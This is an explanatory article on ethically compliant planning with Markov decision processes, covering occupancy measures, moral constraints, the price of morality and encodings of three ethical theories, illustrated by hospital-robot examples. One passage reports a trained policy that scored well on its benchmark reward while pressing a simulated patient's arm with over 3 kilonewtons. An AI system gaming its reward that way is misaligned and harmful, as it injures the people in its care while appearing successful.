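# Ethically compliant planning with Markov decision processes, and how it represents affected parties

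## Planning with a Markov decision process, and where other people can appear in it

Ethically compliant planning is an area of artificial intelligence research about machines, such as robots and self-driving cars, that choose whole courses of action. The planner computes the highest-scoring way to do its task that satisfies a formal stand-in for an ethical requirement, such as a list of situations the machine must never bring about or a limit on the harm it may do. The requirements come from moral philosophy, and the mathematics comes mostly from operations research. Nashed, Svegliato and Blodgett (2023), who compared the field with research on fairness in predictive systems in *Fairness and Sequential Decision Making*, knew of no ethical planner in real-world operation.

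Most of these planners use the Markov decision process (MDP), a model of sequential choice that dates from the 1950s. The basic model has one decision-maker and one score. It includes other people affected by the machine only if a designer adds them, and how the designer represents them determines what the planner can take into account.

### States, actions and rewards

An MDP has a set of states, which are the situations the machine can be in, and a set of actions. A transition function $T(s,a,s')$ gives the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. A reward function $R(s,a,s')$ assigns a number to that step, and a start distribution $d(s)$ gives the probability that the process begins in $s$.

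Nashed, Svegliato and Blodgett illustrate this with a power plant that serves several neighbourhoods. A state records the current price of power, the demand in each neighbourhood and whether the plant is meeting it. The plant can raise or lower the price or cut neighbourhoods off. The transition function gives the probability that demand rises or falls after a price change. The reward function penalises the plant for outages, overpricing and surplus power it has to store.

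The Markov assumption is that what happens next depends only on the present state and action. The planner can still take past events into account, but only if the designer includes them in the state. For example, if it matters that the plant cut off the same neighbourhood last week, today's state must record that outage.

A policy $\pi$ specifies which action, or which random mix of actions, to take in each state. Its value function $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected total reward from starting in $s$ and following the policy. The total usually includes a discount factor $\gamma$, at least 0 and less than 1, which reduces rewards more the later they arrive. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 10 counts as 10 now, 9 one step later and 8.1 the step after that. Discounting keeps the total finite when the process never ends. It also applies to any harm the designer has included in the reward, so at the same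 $\gamma$, an injury fifty steps away counts about 0.5% as much as the same injury now.

For a policy that picks a single action in each state, the value function satisfies a recursion, the Bellman equation:

$$V^\pi(s)=\sum_{s'}T(s,\pi(s),s')\,\bigl[R(s,\pi(s),s')+\gamma V^\pi(s')\bigr]$$

A state is worth the reward of the next step plus the discounted worth of wherever that step leads, averaged over the possible outcomes. The best achievable value $V^*$ obeys the same equation with a choice of the best action in front:

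$$V^*(s)=\max_{a}\sum_{s'}T(s,a,s')\,\bigl[R(s,a,s')+\gamma V^*(s')\bigr]$$

One way to solve the Bellman optimality equation is to guess a value for every state, use the right-hand side to compute new values, and repeat until the values converge. An optimal policy then takes, in each state, an action that attains the maximum. Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2014), in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, state the standard theorem that at least one such policy needs no randomness and is best from every starting state. Both properties can fail when ethical constraints are added.

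### Looking ahead, and the ethical governor

The term $\gamma V^*(s')$ makes the present choice depend on its later consequences. An older design, the ethical governor, has no equivalent. A governor sits between a robot's controller and its motors and passes, alters or blocks each action the controller proposes. The roboticist Ronald Arkin introduced the governor for armed robots, where its job, according to *Mechanical Conscience* (2026), is to keep lethal force within the laws of war and the rules of engagement. In *Ethically Compliant Sequential Decision Making*, Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein call governors myopic because they consider only the immediate reaction at each time step.

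Suppose a delivery van turns into a narrow street. The turn breaks no rule, so a governor allows it. At the far end, the governor can only choose between blocking an ambulance and driving onto a crowded pavement. A planner whose model includes the far end of the street assigns the turn a low value before the van makes it.

The difference is one of degree. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015) describes a "consequence engine", designed by Alan Winfield and colleagues, that looks a short way ahead by simulating the outcome of every available action before the robot moves. In its test scenario, a person is walking towards a hole. The robot normally avoids collisions, but if the simulation predicts a fall, it may bump into the person to prevent it.

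Governors are still useful even when planners are available. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues, 2026) adds a rule-checking layer to a care robot for diabetic patients in rehabilitation. The layer enforces nine rules, each with a default and a list of exceptions. If the patient is not exercising, the robot shows the next exercise after a minute; if the patient has done too few repetitions, it offers encouragement instead; and if the exercises have caused a physical problem, it suspends the session and alerts a nurse. The layer kept the robot to its rules in simulation and on a real machine, with negligible delay. It also has the advantage of not needing a table of transition probabilities, whereas a planner's predictions are only as good as its transition function $T$.

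### Occupancy measures and the dual linear program

There is another way to solve an MDP, and ethical planners use it heavily because it makes limits on conduct easy to write down. It treats the problem as a linear program: maximise a weighted sum of unknowns, subject to conditions that are themselves weighted sums. In the so-called dual form, the unknowns are occupancy measures. The occupancy measure $\mu(s,a)$ is the expected discounted number of times that a policy takes action $a$ in state $s$:

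$$\mu(s,a)=\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,\Pr(s_t=s,\ a_t=a)$$

A visit at the start counts as 1, a visit one step later as $\gamma$, and so on. A robot that waits forever in one spot with $\gamma=0.9$ builds up an occupancy of $1+0.9+0.81+\dots=10$ there. The program reads:

$$\max_{\mu}\ \sum_{s,a}\mu(s,a)\sum_{s'}T(s,a,s')\,R(s,a,s')$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{a'}\mu(s',a')=d(s')+\gamma\sum_{s,a}T(s,a,s')\,\mu(s,a)\ \text{ for every } s',\qquad \mu(s,a)\ge 0$$

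The objective multiplies the expected reward of each state-action pair by how often the pair occurs. Svegliato and colleagues print it without the factor $T(s,a,s')$, which is needed to weight outcomes by their probability. The equality sets the discounted visits to $s'$ equal to the chance of starting there plus the discounted flow into it. *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023) notes that these flow conditions are necessary and sufficient for a set of non-negative numbers to be a valid occupancy measure.

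A policy can be recovered from the occupancies by setting the probability of taking $a$ in $s$ to $\mu(s,a)$ divided by the total occupancy of $s$. In states that the policy never reaches, any action can be chosen. *Linear Programming Methods* (2009), a chapter of lecture notes, calls the occupancies "state-action frequencies" and multiplies them by one minus the discount factor, so that they add up to 1 and can be read as proportions of time.

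Many statements about behaviour can be written as statements about $\mu$, which makes it useful for ethics. "Never enter this room" means that every occupancy of the room is zero, and "rarely enter it" limits their sum. However, $\mu$ does not preserve the order of events. If a nurse must give permission before the robot enters, the state must record whether she has given it.

### Limits and multiple objectives

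A constrained MDP keeps the task reward and adds one or more further quantities, each with its own limit. Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, write the problem as maximising expected reward while keeping each further total at or above a threshold. A harm must instead stay below its threshold, so the sign flips. Each limit adds only one line to the linear program, but the best policy may then have to randomise. For example, a van might drive past a school, which is quick and counts as one unit of risk, or around it, which is slow and counts as none. If the limit is half a unit in expectation, the best policy chooses the risky route half the time. Tercan and Ozay also stress that a policy which is optimal for one start distribution may not be optimal for another, so a planner may have to solve the problem again when the distribution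 changes. Because the limit applies to an average over starting states, harm from a rare starting state adds little to the total. If a robot begins its day on the children's ward one morning in a hundred, any harm it does from there is counted at a hundredth of its size.

A multi-objective MDP (MOMDP) replaces the single reward with a vector, one entry for each objective. If one policy is quicker and another cleaner, the vectors alone don't determine which is better, but they can be used to rule out policies that are not Pareto optimal. *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets* (2026) defines a result as Pareto optimal if no achievable alternative is at least as good on every objective and better on one. To choose among the remaining results, somebody has to supply a scalarization function, which turns the vector into one number, most simply by a weighted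 sum. Roijers and colleagues doubt that people can always supply the weights in advance. In their example, a new train line would spoil a beautiful view, and a committee may find it much easier to pick from a set of finished plans than to put a value on the view beforehand. They also distinguish objectives from constraints. A policy that breaks a constraint ranks below every policy that meets all of them, however well it does on everything else, whereas a loss on a weighted objective can be offset by gains on others.

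### Three ways to put a person into the model

The simplest way to represent people is as a feature of the state. In the self-driving car that Svegliato and colleagues simulate, each road has pedestrian traffic that is light with probability 0.8 and heavy with probability 0.2. The car observes which it is and chooses a speed. The task model includes pedestrians in no other way. It has no state for a collision, and its reward measures only time, so heavy pedestrian traffic has no effect on the car's choice of speed unless an ethical rule refers to it. Patients appear in the care robot's rules in much the same way, as conditions that trigger responses.

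Adding a single feature takes little extra computation, but the number of states grows exponentially with the number of features, so designers leave some out. Nashed, Svegliato and Blodgett explain that when two situations share a state, the planner must treat them alike, even if an action that is harmless in one is cruel in the other. In the power plant example, merging several neighbourhoods into one can needlessly leave people without electricity.

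A penalty term goes further because it penalizes what happens. The same simulated car has a duty of careful operation, which it neglects by driving at high speed, or at normal speed in heavy pedestrian traffic. Each neglect incurs a penalty whose size the designer sets. If the penalty is part of the reward, it is measured in the same unit as minutes saved, and, as Nashed, Svegliato and Blodgett point out, some amount of future reward will always outweigh it. If penalties are instead totaled separately under their own limit, as in a constrained MDP, extra reward can't make up for exceeding that limit. Either way, the number doesn't show who bears the harm, since ten pedestrians at slight risk and one at grave risk can produce the same penalty.

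The fullest representation gives each party its own states and values. Nashed, Svegliato and Zilberstein do this in *Ethically Compliant Planning within Moral Communities* for the "moral community", the agents whose interests count in the decision. In their test case, two lanes of a road merge into one. Every other vehicle has its own position and value function, and loses one unit for each time step it waits to merge. A driver stuck in the slow lane is therefore worse off in the model, whether or not the deciding car's own reward changes. However, the designer still wrote those values, and all the vehicles share an identical model, so a driver rushing to a hospital loses as much per step as someone driving for pleasure.

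People can also appear in a fourth place, the transition function, where they are easy to overlook. *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Makarova and Abbas, 2025) uses a home care robot as its example and states that its method treats all other agents as part of the environment's randomness. The person in the robot's care is then part of the transition probabilities. This can hide harm to people. In the power plant example, a household that turns off its heating because it cannot afford the new price appears as a fall in demand, which makes the plant's load easier to balance.

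### A robot, a corridor and two patients

A small invented example helps compare these representations. A hospital robot has to deliver medicine, and it can either go through a corridor where two patients, A and B, are resting or take a detour. The corridor has a task value of 10, and the detour has a task value of 7. Using the corridor lowers A's well-being by 4 units but raises B's by 5 because the medicine arrives sooner. The detour doesn't change either patient's well-being.

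| Route | Task value | Change in A's well-being | Change in B's well-being |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 10 | −4 | +5 |
| Detour | 7 | 0 | 0 |

This MDP has one starting state and two actions, either of which ends the process. Because there is only one decision, discounting does not matter. The task value covers only the delivery, not the patients' well-being.

Suppose the designer represents the patients by one state feature, "someone is resting in the corridor". This feature is true here, but it would also be true if the robot's passing hurt both patients. Whoever sets the penalty for using the occupied corridor is therefore judging, perhaps without noticing, whether B's gain makes up for A's loss. A model with separate values for each patient records both A's −4 and B's +5. It still needs a rule for choosing a route based on those values, and rules that sound equally reasonable can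 lead to different routes.

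## How a moral principle becomes a constraint on a plan

Setting a penalty in the corridor example was awkward because it meant weighing patients' well-being against the value of a delivery. Svegliato and colleagues avoid that comparison by putting the task in one model and the ethical requirement in another, and allowing the planner to choose only among policies that meet the requirement. They call a planner built this way an ethically compliant autonomous system (ECAS).

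### Task model, ethical context and moral principle

An ECAS has a task model $D$, an ethical context $E$ and a moral principle $\rho$. The task model is usually an MDP, though the construction also allows models in which the machine can't observe the full state. For a self-driving car, it contains the map, the possible speeds and the time each road takes. The ethical context holds the information needed to judge the car's conduct, such as a list of forbidden states or a table of penalties for neglected duties. The moral principle uses that information to label each policy in the set $\Pi$ of all policies:

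$$\rho:\Pi\to\{\text{moral},\ \text{immoral}\}$$

The planner then looks for the best policy that carries the label "moral":

$$\max_{\pi\in\Pi}\ V^{\pi}\quad\text{subject to}\quad\rho(\pi)$$

The solution is the optimal moral policy, $\pi^*_\rho$. Without $\rho$, a planner would choose the optimal amoral policy, $\pi^*$. The two policies are the same when the best way to do the task is acceptable under $\rho$.

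Because $\rho$ has only two outputs, it treats a policy that barely satisfies the principle the same as one that satisfies it easily, and the planner chooses between them by task value. If a principle allows one careless act per trip, and carelessness saves time, the optimal moral policy includes that one act. A developer who wants "as few as possible, and never more than one" has to write a stricter principle than a limit of one.

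In 2020, Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein set out the same construction in a two-page paper, *An Integrated Approach to Moral Autonomous Systems*. An engineer chose the form of the task model, and an ethicist chose the form of the ethical context. A developer makes both choices in the 2021 version. In Morality.js, the researchers' open-source library, the developer passes an agent and an ethical theory to a solving function as separate arguments, so the theory can change without changes to the task model.

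### Rewriting the principle in occupancy measures

A computer can't check policies one at a time, since a policy may mix its actions in infinitely many proportions. The principle has to become a condition on the unknowns of the dual linear program, the occupancy measures $\mu(s,a)$. Svegliato and colleagues' Theorem 1 states that any moral principle can be rewritten this way. In their proof sketch, they take the rule for recovering a policy from its occupancies,

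$$\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{\mu(s,a)}{\sum_{a'}\mu(s,a')},$$

and substitute the right-hand side wherever $\rho$ refers to $\pi$. The result is a moral constraint $c_\rho(\mu)$, which joins the flow conditions in the program.

The sketch doesn't cover states that the policy never visits, where the fraction is zero divided by zero. A principle about how the robot would treat patients on a ward it never enters therefore can't be translated into a constraint unless the designer gives that ward some chance of being the starting point.

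A ban simply sets occupancies to zero. "Take action $a$ on at most a tenth of visits to $s$" starts out as a limit on a fraction, but multiplying through by the denominator gives $\mu(s,a)\le 0.1\sum_{a'}\mu(s,a')$. Both constraints are linear. "Treat wards 1 and 2 alike" is harder. It requires the same action probabilities in two states, and clearing the fractions leaves products of unknowns:

$$\mu(s_1,a)\sum_{a'}\mu(s_2,a')=\mu(s_2,a)\sum_{a'}\mu(s_1,a')$$

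Whether a moral constraint is linear affects how the problem can be solved. The flow conditions confine $\mu$ to a region with flat faces, and a linear objective reaches its maximum at one of the region's corners. A linear moral constraint cuts this region along a plane. If any of the region remains, it still has flat faces and corners, so standard techniques such as the simplex method still find the best policy. A nonlinear constraint can leave a curved or dented region, where a solver may stop at a policy that is better only than similar policies.

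Svegliato and colleagues suggest nonlinear principles for utilitarianism and Kantian ethics. Nashed and colleagues later found a linear form for one version of utilitarianism. They work out in advance which actions in each state fail to meet its standard and set the occupancies of those actions to zero.

The hospital example can be solved by hand. Let $x$ be the occupancy of the corridor action and $y$ that of the detour. The robot decides once, so $x+y=1$, and the program maximises $10x+7y$. Without a moral constraint, the answer is $x=1$, with a value of 10. If the hospital forbids the occupied corridor, the added constraint $x=0$ leaves $y=1$ and a value of 7.

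### The price of morality

The price of morality is the largest loss of task value, over all states, that results from obeying the principle:

$$\psi=\max_{s}\ \bigl|V^{\pi^*_\rho}(s)-V^{\pi^*}(s)\bigr|$$

In the hospital example, the loss from following the moral principle is $10-7=3$. In the 2020 paper's demonstration, a robot crossing a library has a duty to stay quiet and keep its distance from people. It therefore takes a longer path, and the loss is 12.7, or 15.2%.

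Nashed and colleagues say they chose the maximum as a conservative measure, because an average could hide a severe loss in a few states. As a result, loosening the tolerance in their experiments sometimes produced a policy that did the task better without changing the price of morality, because the improvement lay outside the worst-affected state. The maximum also covers states that the moral policy never reaches. The linear program leaves the action in those states open, so two planners that behave identically could have different prices of morality.

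$\psi$ measures only the loss in task value. Forbidding the corridor spares patient A a loss of 4 and denies patient B a gain of 5, but neither number is used to calculate $\psi$, which would still be 3 if B stood to gain 50.

### When no moral policy exists

Suppose the detour closes for repairs. Then $y=0$ as well, and no numbers satisfy $x=0$, $y=0$ and $x+y=1$ together. An ECAS is realizable if at least one policy satisfies its moral principle, so this one is unrealizable.

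Svegliato and colleagues advise the developer to reconsider the moral implications of the system. The developer could extend the task model, for instance with an action that lets the robot wait or call a porter, or adjust the ethical context if they judge that safe. Nashed and colleagues count the possibility of failure as a benefit, because it makes practitioners ask whether an autonomous system is the right solution at all. A planner with a penalty in its reward would give no such warning. With a penalty of 50 on the corridor and no other route, it would send the robot through at a total value of −40.

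But the warning is only useful if someone heeds it. A developer can instead raise the tolerance until the solver returns a policy, which weakens the requirement so that the task can go ahead.

### The case for keeping ethics out of the reward

Svegliato and colleagues give two reasons for not simply subtracting a penalty from the task reward. Small changes to a reward function can cause large changes in behaviour, and a single total needs a conversion rate between things with no common unit, such as minutes saved and pedestrians endangered. For the second reason, they cite a 2016 research agenda by Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* warns that naive attempts to formalise a goal, such as curing Parkinson's disease without doing anything drastic, usually end up rewarding unintended behaviour.

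Both problems occur in the hospital example. With a penalty of 2.9, the corridor has a value of 7.1, and the robot chooses it over the detour. With a penalty of 3.1, the value falls to 6.9, and the robot takes the detour. If the medicine then becomes more urgent and the corridor's task value rises to 12, the robot goes back to the corridor, even though the moral judgment about the patients hasn't changed. A ban would keep the robot out of the corridor regardless of the delivery's value.

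Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, make a similar argument about training neural networks. They argue that a penalty weight has no meaning on its own, whereas a limit is in the same units as the thing it limits, so people can check and contest it. Loosening a limit visibly changes the problem, while lowering a weight can look like routine tuning.

The obvious objection is that a limit is also a number somebody has to choose. Replace the ban with a tolerance $\tau$ on A's expected loss. Each trip through the corridor costs A 4 units, so the constraint is $4x\le\tau$. For any $\tau$ between 0 and 4, the planner uses the corridor as often as the limit allows, and the task value is

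$$10\cdot\frac{\tau}{4}+7\left(1-\frac{\tau}{4}\right)=7+0.75\,\tau.$$

With $\tau=1$, the robot takes the corridor a quarter of the time, for a value of 7.75. Each further unit of expected harm to A adds 0.75 units of task value. There is still an exchange rate between harm and task value, but it now follows from $\tau$ and nobody has to state it. Ramirez and colleagues accept the general point that in convex problems, which include linear programs, the right penalty weight makes the constrained solution an optimal solution to the penalised problem.

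At a weight of 0.75 per unit of A's loss, both routes are worth 7, so the weighted planner has no reason to use the corridor a quarter of the time instead of always. Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, give a clearer example of behaviour that a constraint can guarantee but no fixed weighting can. A robot must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions, and otherwise as much time as possible at a base between them. It can do this by choosing at random between the two available moves at each step. But for any fixed weights on the three places, some policy without randomness is optimal, and such a policy always heads from the base to the same region and never visits the other.

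The conversion problem also arises within the ethical context. Separating duties from task reward prevents trade-offs between the two, but when one tolerance covers several duties, their penalties still trade off against each other. If neglecting one duty carries a penalty of 3 and neglecting another carries a penalty of 1, three lapses in the lesser duty count the same as one in the greater.

Constraints can also have unpredictable effects, which weakens the argument from unpredictability. In Nashed and colleagues' lane-merging tests, the policy changed abruptly at particular tolerances. They concede that it remains hard to predict which policy a principle will produce, though they still prefer constraints to edited rewards. The best reasons for keeping the principle separate from the task reward are that somebody has to state the limit, task reward can't override it, and the planner stops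 if the requirement can't be met. These advantages matter most for firm requirements. Ramirez and colleagues themselves recommend penalties for soft preferences that have no clear threshold.

### Testing the separation on developers

Svegliato and colleagues also ran a user study with seven planning and robotics experts, who had experience with MDPs but not with ethics. Each expert received the task model of a self-driving car that could start anywhere in a simulated city and had to reach an office. The rules prohibited high speed in heavy pedestrian traffic. They allowed high speed in light traffic, or normal speed in heavy traffic, at most once per trip on average. Each expert completed two tasks in random order. In one, they enforced the rules by editing the reward function, and in the other, by defining an ethical context of duties, penalties and a tolerance.

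| Method | Resulting policies | Mean development time |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical context | All optimal for the task within the rules, with exactly one violation | 24 minutes |
| Edited reward | Most either broke the rules or did the task more slowly than necessary | 45 minutes |

The aggressive policies from edited rewards committed more than one violation and arrived sooner. The conservative ones committed fewer than one and arrived later.

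The difference is striking, but the rules suited a constraint. "At most once in expectation" is already a tolerance of one, so an expert could copy it almost directly into the ethical context. A reward function has no obvious place for it. With a flat penalty, the car breaks the rule wherever the time saved exceeds the penalty. The number of such roads depends on where the trip starts, which probably explains much of the scatter. A vaguer request, such as preferring quiet streets when the delay is small, might well have suited a reward function better.

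Seven people can be enough to show a direction. If the ethical context made no real difference to speed, the chance of all seven differing in the same direction would be 1 in 64. But Svegliato and colleagues report only the two means, with no spread or significance test, so it's unclear how consistent the saving was. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) did report significance in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, with only 11 participants. They gave practitioners a score for how well a reward function matches a person's preferences, and the practitioners' success rate at picking rewards that trained good policies rose by 41%.

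There is better evidence that experts write bad rewards. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues asked 30 expert practitioners to design a reward for an agent that has to find food and water in a small grid. They found that 53% of the experts wrote a reward whose optimal policy departed from the task. The experts tended to score each action by how good it seemed at that moment, although the learning algorithm adds rewards up over time. The study did not test constraints, so it supports only the half of the comparison about rewards.

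The 45-minute figure is also out of date. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) notes that rewards written by language models typically far outperform human-written ones. But a high score did not guarantee good behavior. One policy trained to scratch a simulated patient's itch scored well on the benchmark's own reward, even though at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with over 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms. An explicit limit on contact force would have ruled that out, but someone would have had to think of including it.

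### The model and the world

Any policy the solver returns satisfies the moral principle in the model. In their ethics statement, Svegliato and colleagues warn that this does not guarantee perfect compliance in the real world, because the system is only as good as its task model, ethical framework and ethical context. Suppose the hospital's detour has a fire door that is shut on one trip in ten, and staff then send the robot back through the corridor. If the designer left the door out of the model, the constraint $x=0$ still holds in the model, but in the hospital A loses an average of 0.4 units per delivery.

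An error in the ethical context is harder to notice, because the planner will satisfy a badly chosen requirement as exactly as a good one. Svegliato and colleagues recommend continual feedback from a range of stakeholders, and they tell developers not to choose a framework for its ease of implementation. Following that advice can mean giving up the convenience of linear constraints. Patients could reasonably want the rule about treating two wards alike, but a developer in a hurry has a computational reason to drop it.

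They also propose ethical documentation that lists a system's moral requirements and their limits. If a car's ethical framework covers pedestrian traffic but not wildlife, the user manual should include that limit. This would help the car's owners decide where to drive it, but the manual isn't given to pedestrians.

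## Divine command, prima facie duties and virtue ethics as constraints

In their 2021 paper, Svegliato and colleagues wrote moral principles for three theories: divine command theory, the theory of prima facie duties and virtue ethics. All three become linear constraints on the occupancy measures, so a standard solver can handle them. The researchers call the encodings simplified and warn that they may not capture every nuance of the theories. In each case, the constraint the solver enforces also differs from the printed principle, which matters to anyone who wants to reuse the principle.

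### Forbidden states

Divine command theory holds that moral obligations depend on God and that the right action is the one God commands. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Divine Command Theory*, every version shares this claim, but the content of the commands varies with the religion and the philosopher.

The ethical context is a set $F$ of forbidden states. The moral principle requires that no action the policy chooses has any chance of leading to one of them:

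$$\rho_F(\pi)=\bigwedge_{s\in S,\ f\in F}\bigl(T(s,\pi(s),f)=0\bigr)$$

The large $\bigwedge$ means "and", so the condition must hold for every state $s$ and every forbidden state $f$. In occupancy measures, it becomes

$$T(s,a,f)\,\mu(s,a)=0\quad\text{for every } s,\ a \text{ and } f.$$

If taking action $a$ in state $s$ might lead to $f$, then $T(s,a,f)$ is positive and $\mu(s,a)$ must be zero, so the robot never takes $a$ in $s$. If $a$ can't lead to $f$ from $s$, the equation holds for any value of $\mu(s,a)$.

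These two conditions aren't equivalent, because the principle covers every state in the model, while the occupancy version covers only states that the policy reaches. Suppose the hospital robot's model includes a staircase on which every action risks a fall, and "fallen" is a forbidden state. A robot that never goes near the stairs satisfies the occupancy version. Under the printed principle, all the robot's policies are immoral, because the principle also covers what the robot would do on the stairs. The problem is worse if a fallen robot stays fallen whatever it does, because the forbidden state then leads to itself with probability 1, and no policy for any task can satisfy the principle. The occupancy version is more sensible, and the solver uses it.

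Both versions treat a one-in-a-million risk like a certainty. In their 2020 library demonstration, Svegliato and colleagues gave each of the robot's moves a small chance of slipping sideways. If they had forbidden a square next to an aisle, the robot could not have moved past that square along the aisle, because it might have slipped onto it. With enough noise in the model, even a short list of forbidden states can leave no acceptable policy.

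The encoding keeps little of divine command theory except the absoluteness of the commands. In Morality.js's sample code, the divine command is the list 0, 4, 10, for a grid of 15 squares. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theological Voluntarism* explains that, on a common version of the theory, a type of act is obligatory because God has commanded acts of that type. The encoding doesn't represent this reason, so the same list could express a safety inspector's rules. It also represents commands as restrictions on states rather than acts. To forbid lying, a designer has to add a state in which the robot has just lied and forbid that state. To command visits to the sick, the designer has to add and forbid a state in which the day has ended without a visit.

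An old objection to divine command theory also applies to its encoding. If a command is enough to make an act obligatory, then anything the commander can command could become obligatory. The theory's defenders can reply that God is good, but that reply doesn't work for the planner because its list comes from a developer.

### Duties, penalties and a tolerance

Ross (1930) argued in *What Makes Right Acts Right?* that several basic considerations make acts right or wrong, including promises, past wrongs, gratitude, the good we can do and the harm we can avoid. He called them prima facie duties because each counts for or against an act without settling whether the act is right. If someone can prevent a serious accident only by missing a trivial appointment with a friend, the promise to meet still counts, but the duty to help is stronger.

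The ethical context contains a set of duties $\Delta$, a penalty function $\phi(\delta,s)$ for neglecting duty $\delta$ in state $s$, and a tolerance $\tau$. The principle limits the expected total penalty:

$$\rho_\Delta(\pi)=\Bigl[\sum_{s}d(s)\,J^\pi(s)\le\tau\Bigr]$$

$$J^\pi(s)=\sum_{s'}T(s,\pi(s),s')\Bigl[\sum_{\delta\in\Delta_{s'}}\phi(\delta,s')+J^\pi(s')\Bigr]$$

Here $\Delta_{s'}$ is the set of duties that the robot neglects in $s'$. $J^\pi(s)$ adds the penalties of the next state to everything that follows, so it has the form of a value function, but without the discount factor $\gamma$. The constraint for the solver is

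$$\sum_{s,a}\mu(s,a)\sum_{s'}T(s,a,s')\sum_{\delta\in\Delta_{s'}}\phi(\delta,s')\le\tau.$$

This version discounts penalties, because the occupancies contain $\gamma$. If a hospital robot patrols forever and neglects a duty with a penalty of 1 at every step, its total penalty under the printed principle is infinite. With $\gamma=0.9$, the solver computes a total of 10, so it accepts the policy if the tolerance is 10.

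For a trip that ends, the gap is smaller and depends on $\gamma$. Svegliato and colleagues report neither the discount factor nor the penalties they used in their driving tests, so a reader can't translate their tolerances of 3, 6 and 9 into plain terms such as "three careless acts". A developer can close the gap by writing $\gamma$ into $J^\pi$ and choosing $\tau$ accordingly. If the task is certain to end, the developer could instead leave the penalties undiscounted.

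#### Ross's judgement and the designer's numbers

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* (2010) notes that Ross recognised no general rules for comparing how stringent prima facie duties are. He thought a person should study the situation until they form a "considered opinion (it is never more)" about which duty is more pressing. In the encoding, the designer makes all these comparisons beforehand by choosing $\phi$.

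Adding up considerations is compatible with Ross's view, though, because he held that the right act has the greatest balance of prima facie rightness over prima facie wrongness. The penalties can also vary from state to state, so a designer could record a separate judgement for each situation. Ross thought we should keep a promise that brings someone 1,000 units of good even if breaking it would bring another person 1,001, but that a much larger difference could justify breaking it. A penalty of 200 for breaking the promise would reproduce this verdict, but Ross would have rejected the idea that 200, or any other number, is correct in advance. The designer also has to include the promise in the state, since duties of fidelity, reparation and gratitude depend on what happened earlier.

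The tolerance departs further from the theory. Ross compares the available acts, one of which is right even if every option neglects some duty, whereas the encoding compares each policy with a fixed limit. Suppose the hospital robot has a duty not to disturb patient A, with a penalty of 4, and a duty to bring patient B's medicine promptly, with a penalty of 5. The corridor neglects the duty to A, and the detour neglects the duty to B. Any mixture of the two routes has an expected penalty of at least 4, so with a tolerance of 3 the system is unrealizable. Someone following Ross who agreed that B's claim was more pressing would use the corridor. To get the same answer from the planner, the developer would first have to find the smallest achievable penalty and set the tolerance to that.

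A generous tolerance causes the opposite problem. For Ross, a duty gives way to a more pressing duty. The planner, however, can neglect duties up to the limit even when no other duty is at stake, so the tolerance permits some wrongdoing just to improve task reward, such as by finishing faster.

A tolerance also cannot express an absolute ban. The rules in the user study prohibited high speed in heavy pedestrian traffic, but with a penalty of 1,000 and a tolerance of 1, the constraint still permits it on one trip in a thousand. A planner would normally use the tolerance for lapses that save more time per unit of penalty, but ruling out high speed there entirely requires making it a forbidden state.

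### Copying a moral exemplar

In virtue ethics, the right action is roughly what a virtuous person would characteristically do in the situation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Ethics*, virtue and practical wisdom are central to every form of the theory.

Svegliato and colleagues connect the theory with learning by demonstration, in which a robot copies a skilled human operator. The ethical context is a set $M$ of moral trajectories, each a record of the states an exemplar passed through and the actions they took. The alignment function $\alpha(s,a)$ is true if at least one trajectory contains state $s$ followed by action $a$. The principle requires every choice to pass this test:

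$$\rho_M(\pi)=\bigwedge_{s\in S}\alpha(s,\pi(s))$$

The printed constraint is $\mu(s,a)\le[\alpha(s,a)]$, where the bracket equals 1 if the action passes the test and 0 if it doesn't. The constraint limits the occupancy of an action that no exemplar took to 0, as intended. But it also limits the occupancy of an approved action to 1, which is a mistake because occupancies aren't probabilities and can be well above 1 for an action that the robot repeats.

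The mistake would affect the researchers' own car. Each road takes three actions: turning onto it, accelerating and cruising. A trip along three roads therefore takes nine actions, after which the car stays at its destination. With $\gamma=0.9$, the occupancy of staying there is $0.9^9\times10\approx3.9$. Under the printed constraint, a car that had arrived would have to drive off again to keep that occupancy from exceeding 1. The constraint should instead set $\mu(s,a)=0$ wherever $\alpha$ is false and leave approved actions without a cap. Nashed and colleagues use zero constraints of this kind in their later work on other theories.

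As with forbidden states, the principle covers every state in the model, so it fails if there is even one state that no exemplar visited. The occupancy version only requires the robot to avoid such states, but even this may not be possible. If the lift worked every day that a nurse demonstrated her rounds, the robot has no approved action for a broken lift, and it has no moral policy unless it can find a route with no chance of meeting one. Practical wisdom is supposed to help people in such unfamiliar situations.

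The virtue ethics test ignores an exemplar's reasons, even in familiar situations. A nurse might hurry past sleeping patients because she is carrying urgent medicine, then go back to check on them. If the state doesn't record what she was carrying, the robot may hurry past with clean sheets. Another nurse might walk past slowly and return to her desk. If the state doesn't record how fast the nurses walked either, the robot may hurry past and then leave without checking on the patients, which neither nurse did. Each step matches some exemplar, but the whole sequence could be inconsiderate.

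Jacobs (2023) explains why a virtue ethicist would object. Virtue involves responding to ethical considerations, and the philosopher John McDowell wrote that we grasp right conduct "from the inside out". A tendency to behave in a certain way is not enough, and a table of approved state-action pairs provides only that. *Virtues and rules* describes complaints about "algorithmic" procedures as among the best-known rhetorical tropes in contemporary philosophy, so the objection isn't limited to robots. It matters in practice here because a planner without the nurse's reason can't tell when that reason no longer applies.

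### The driving simulations

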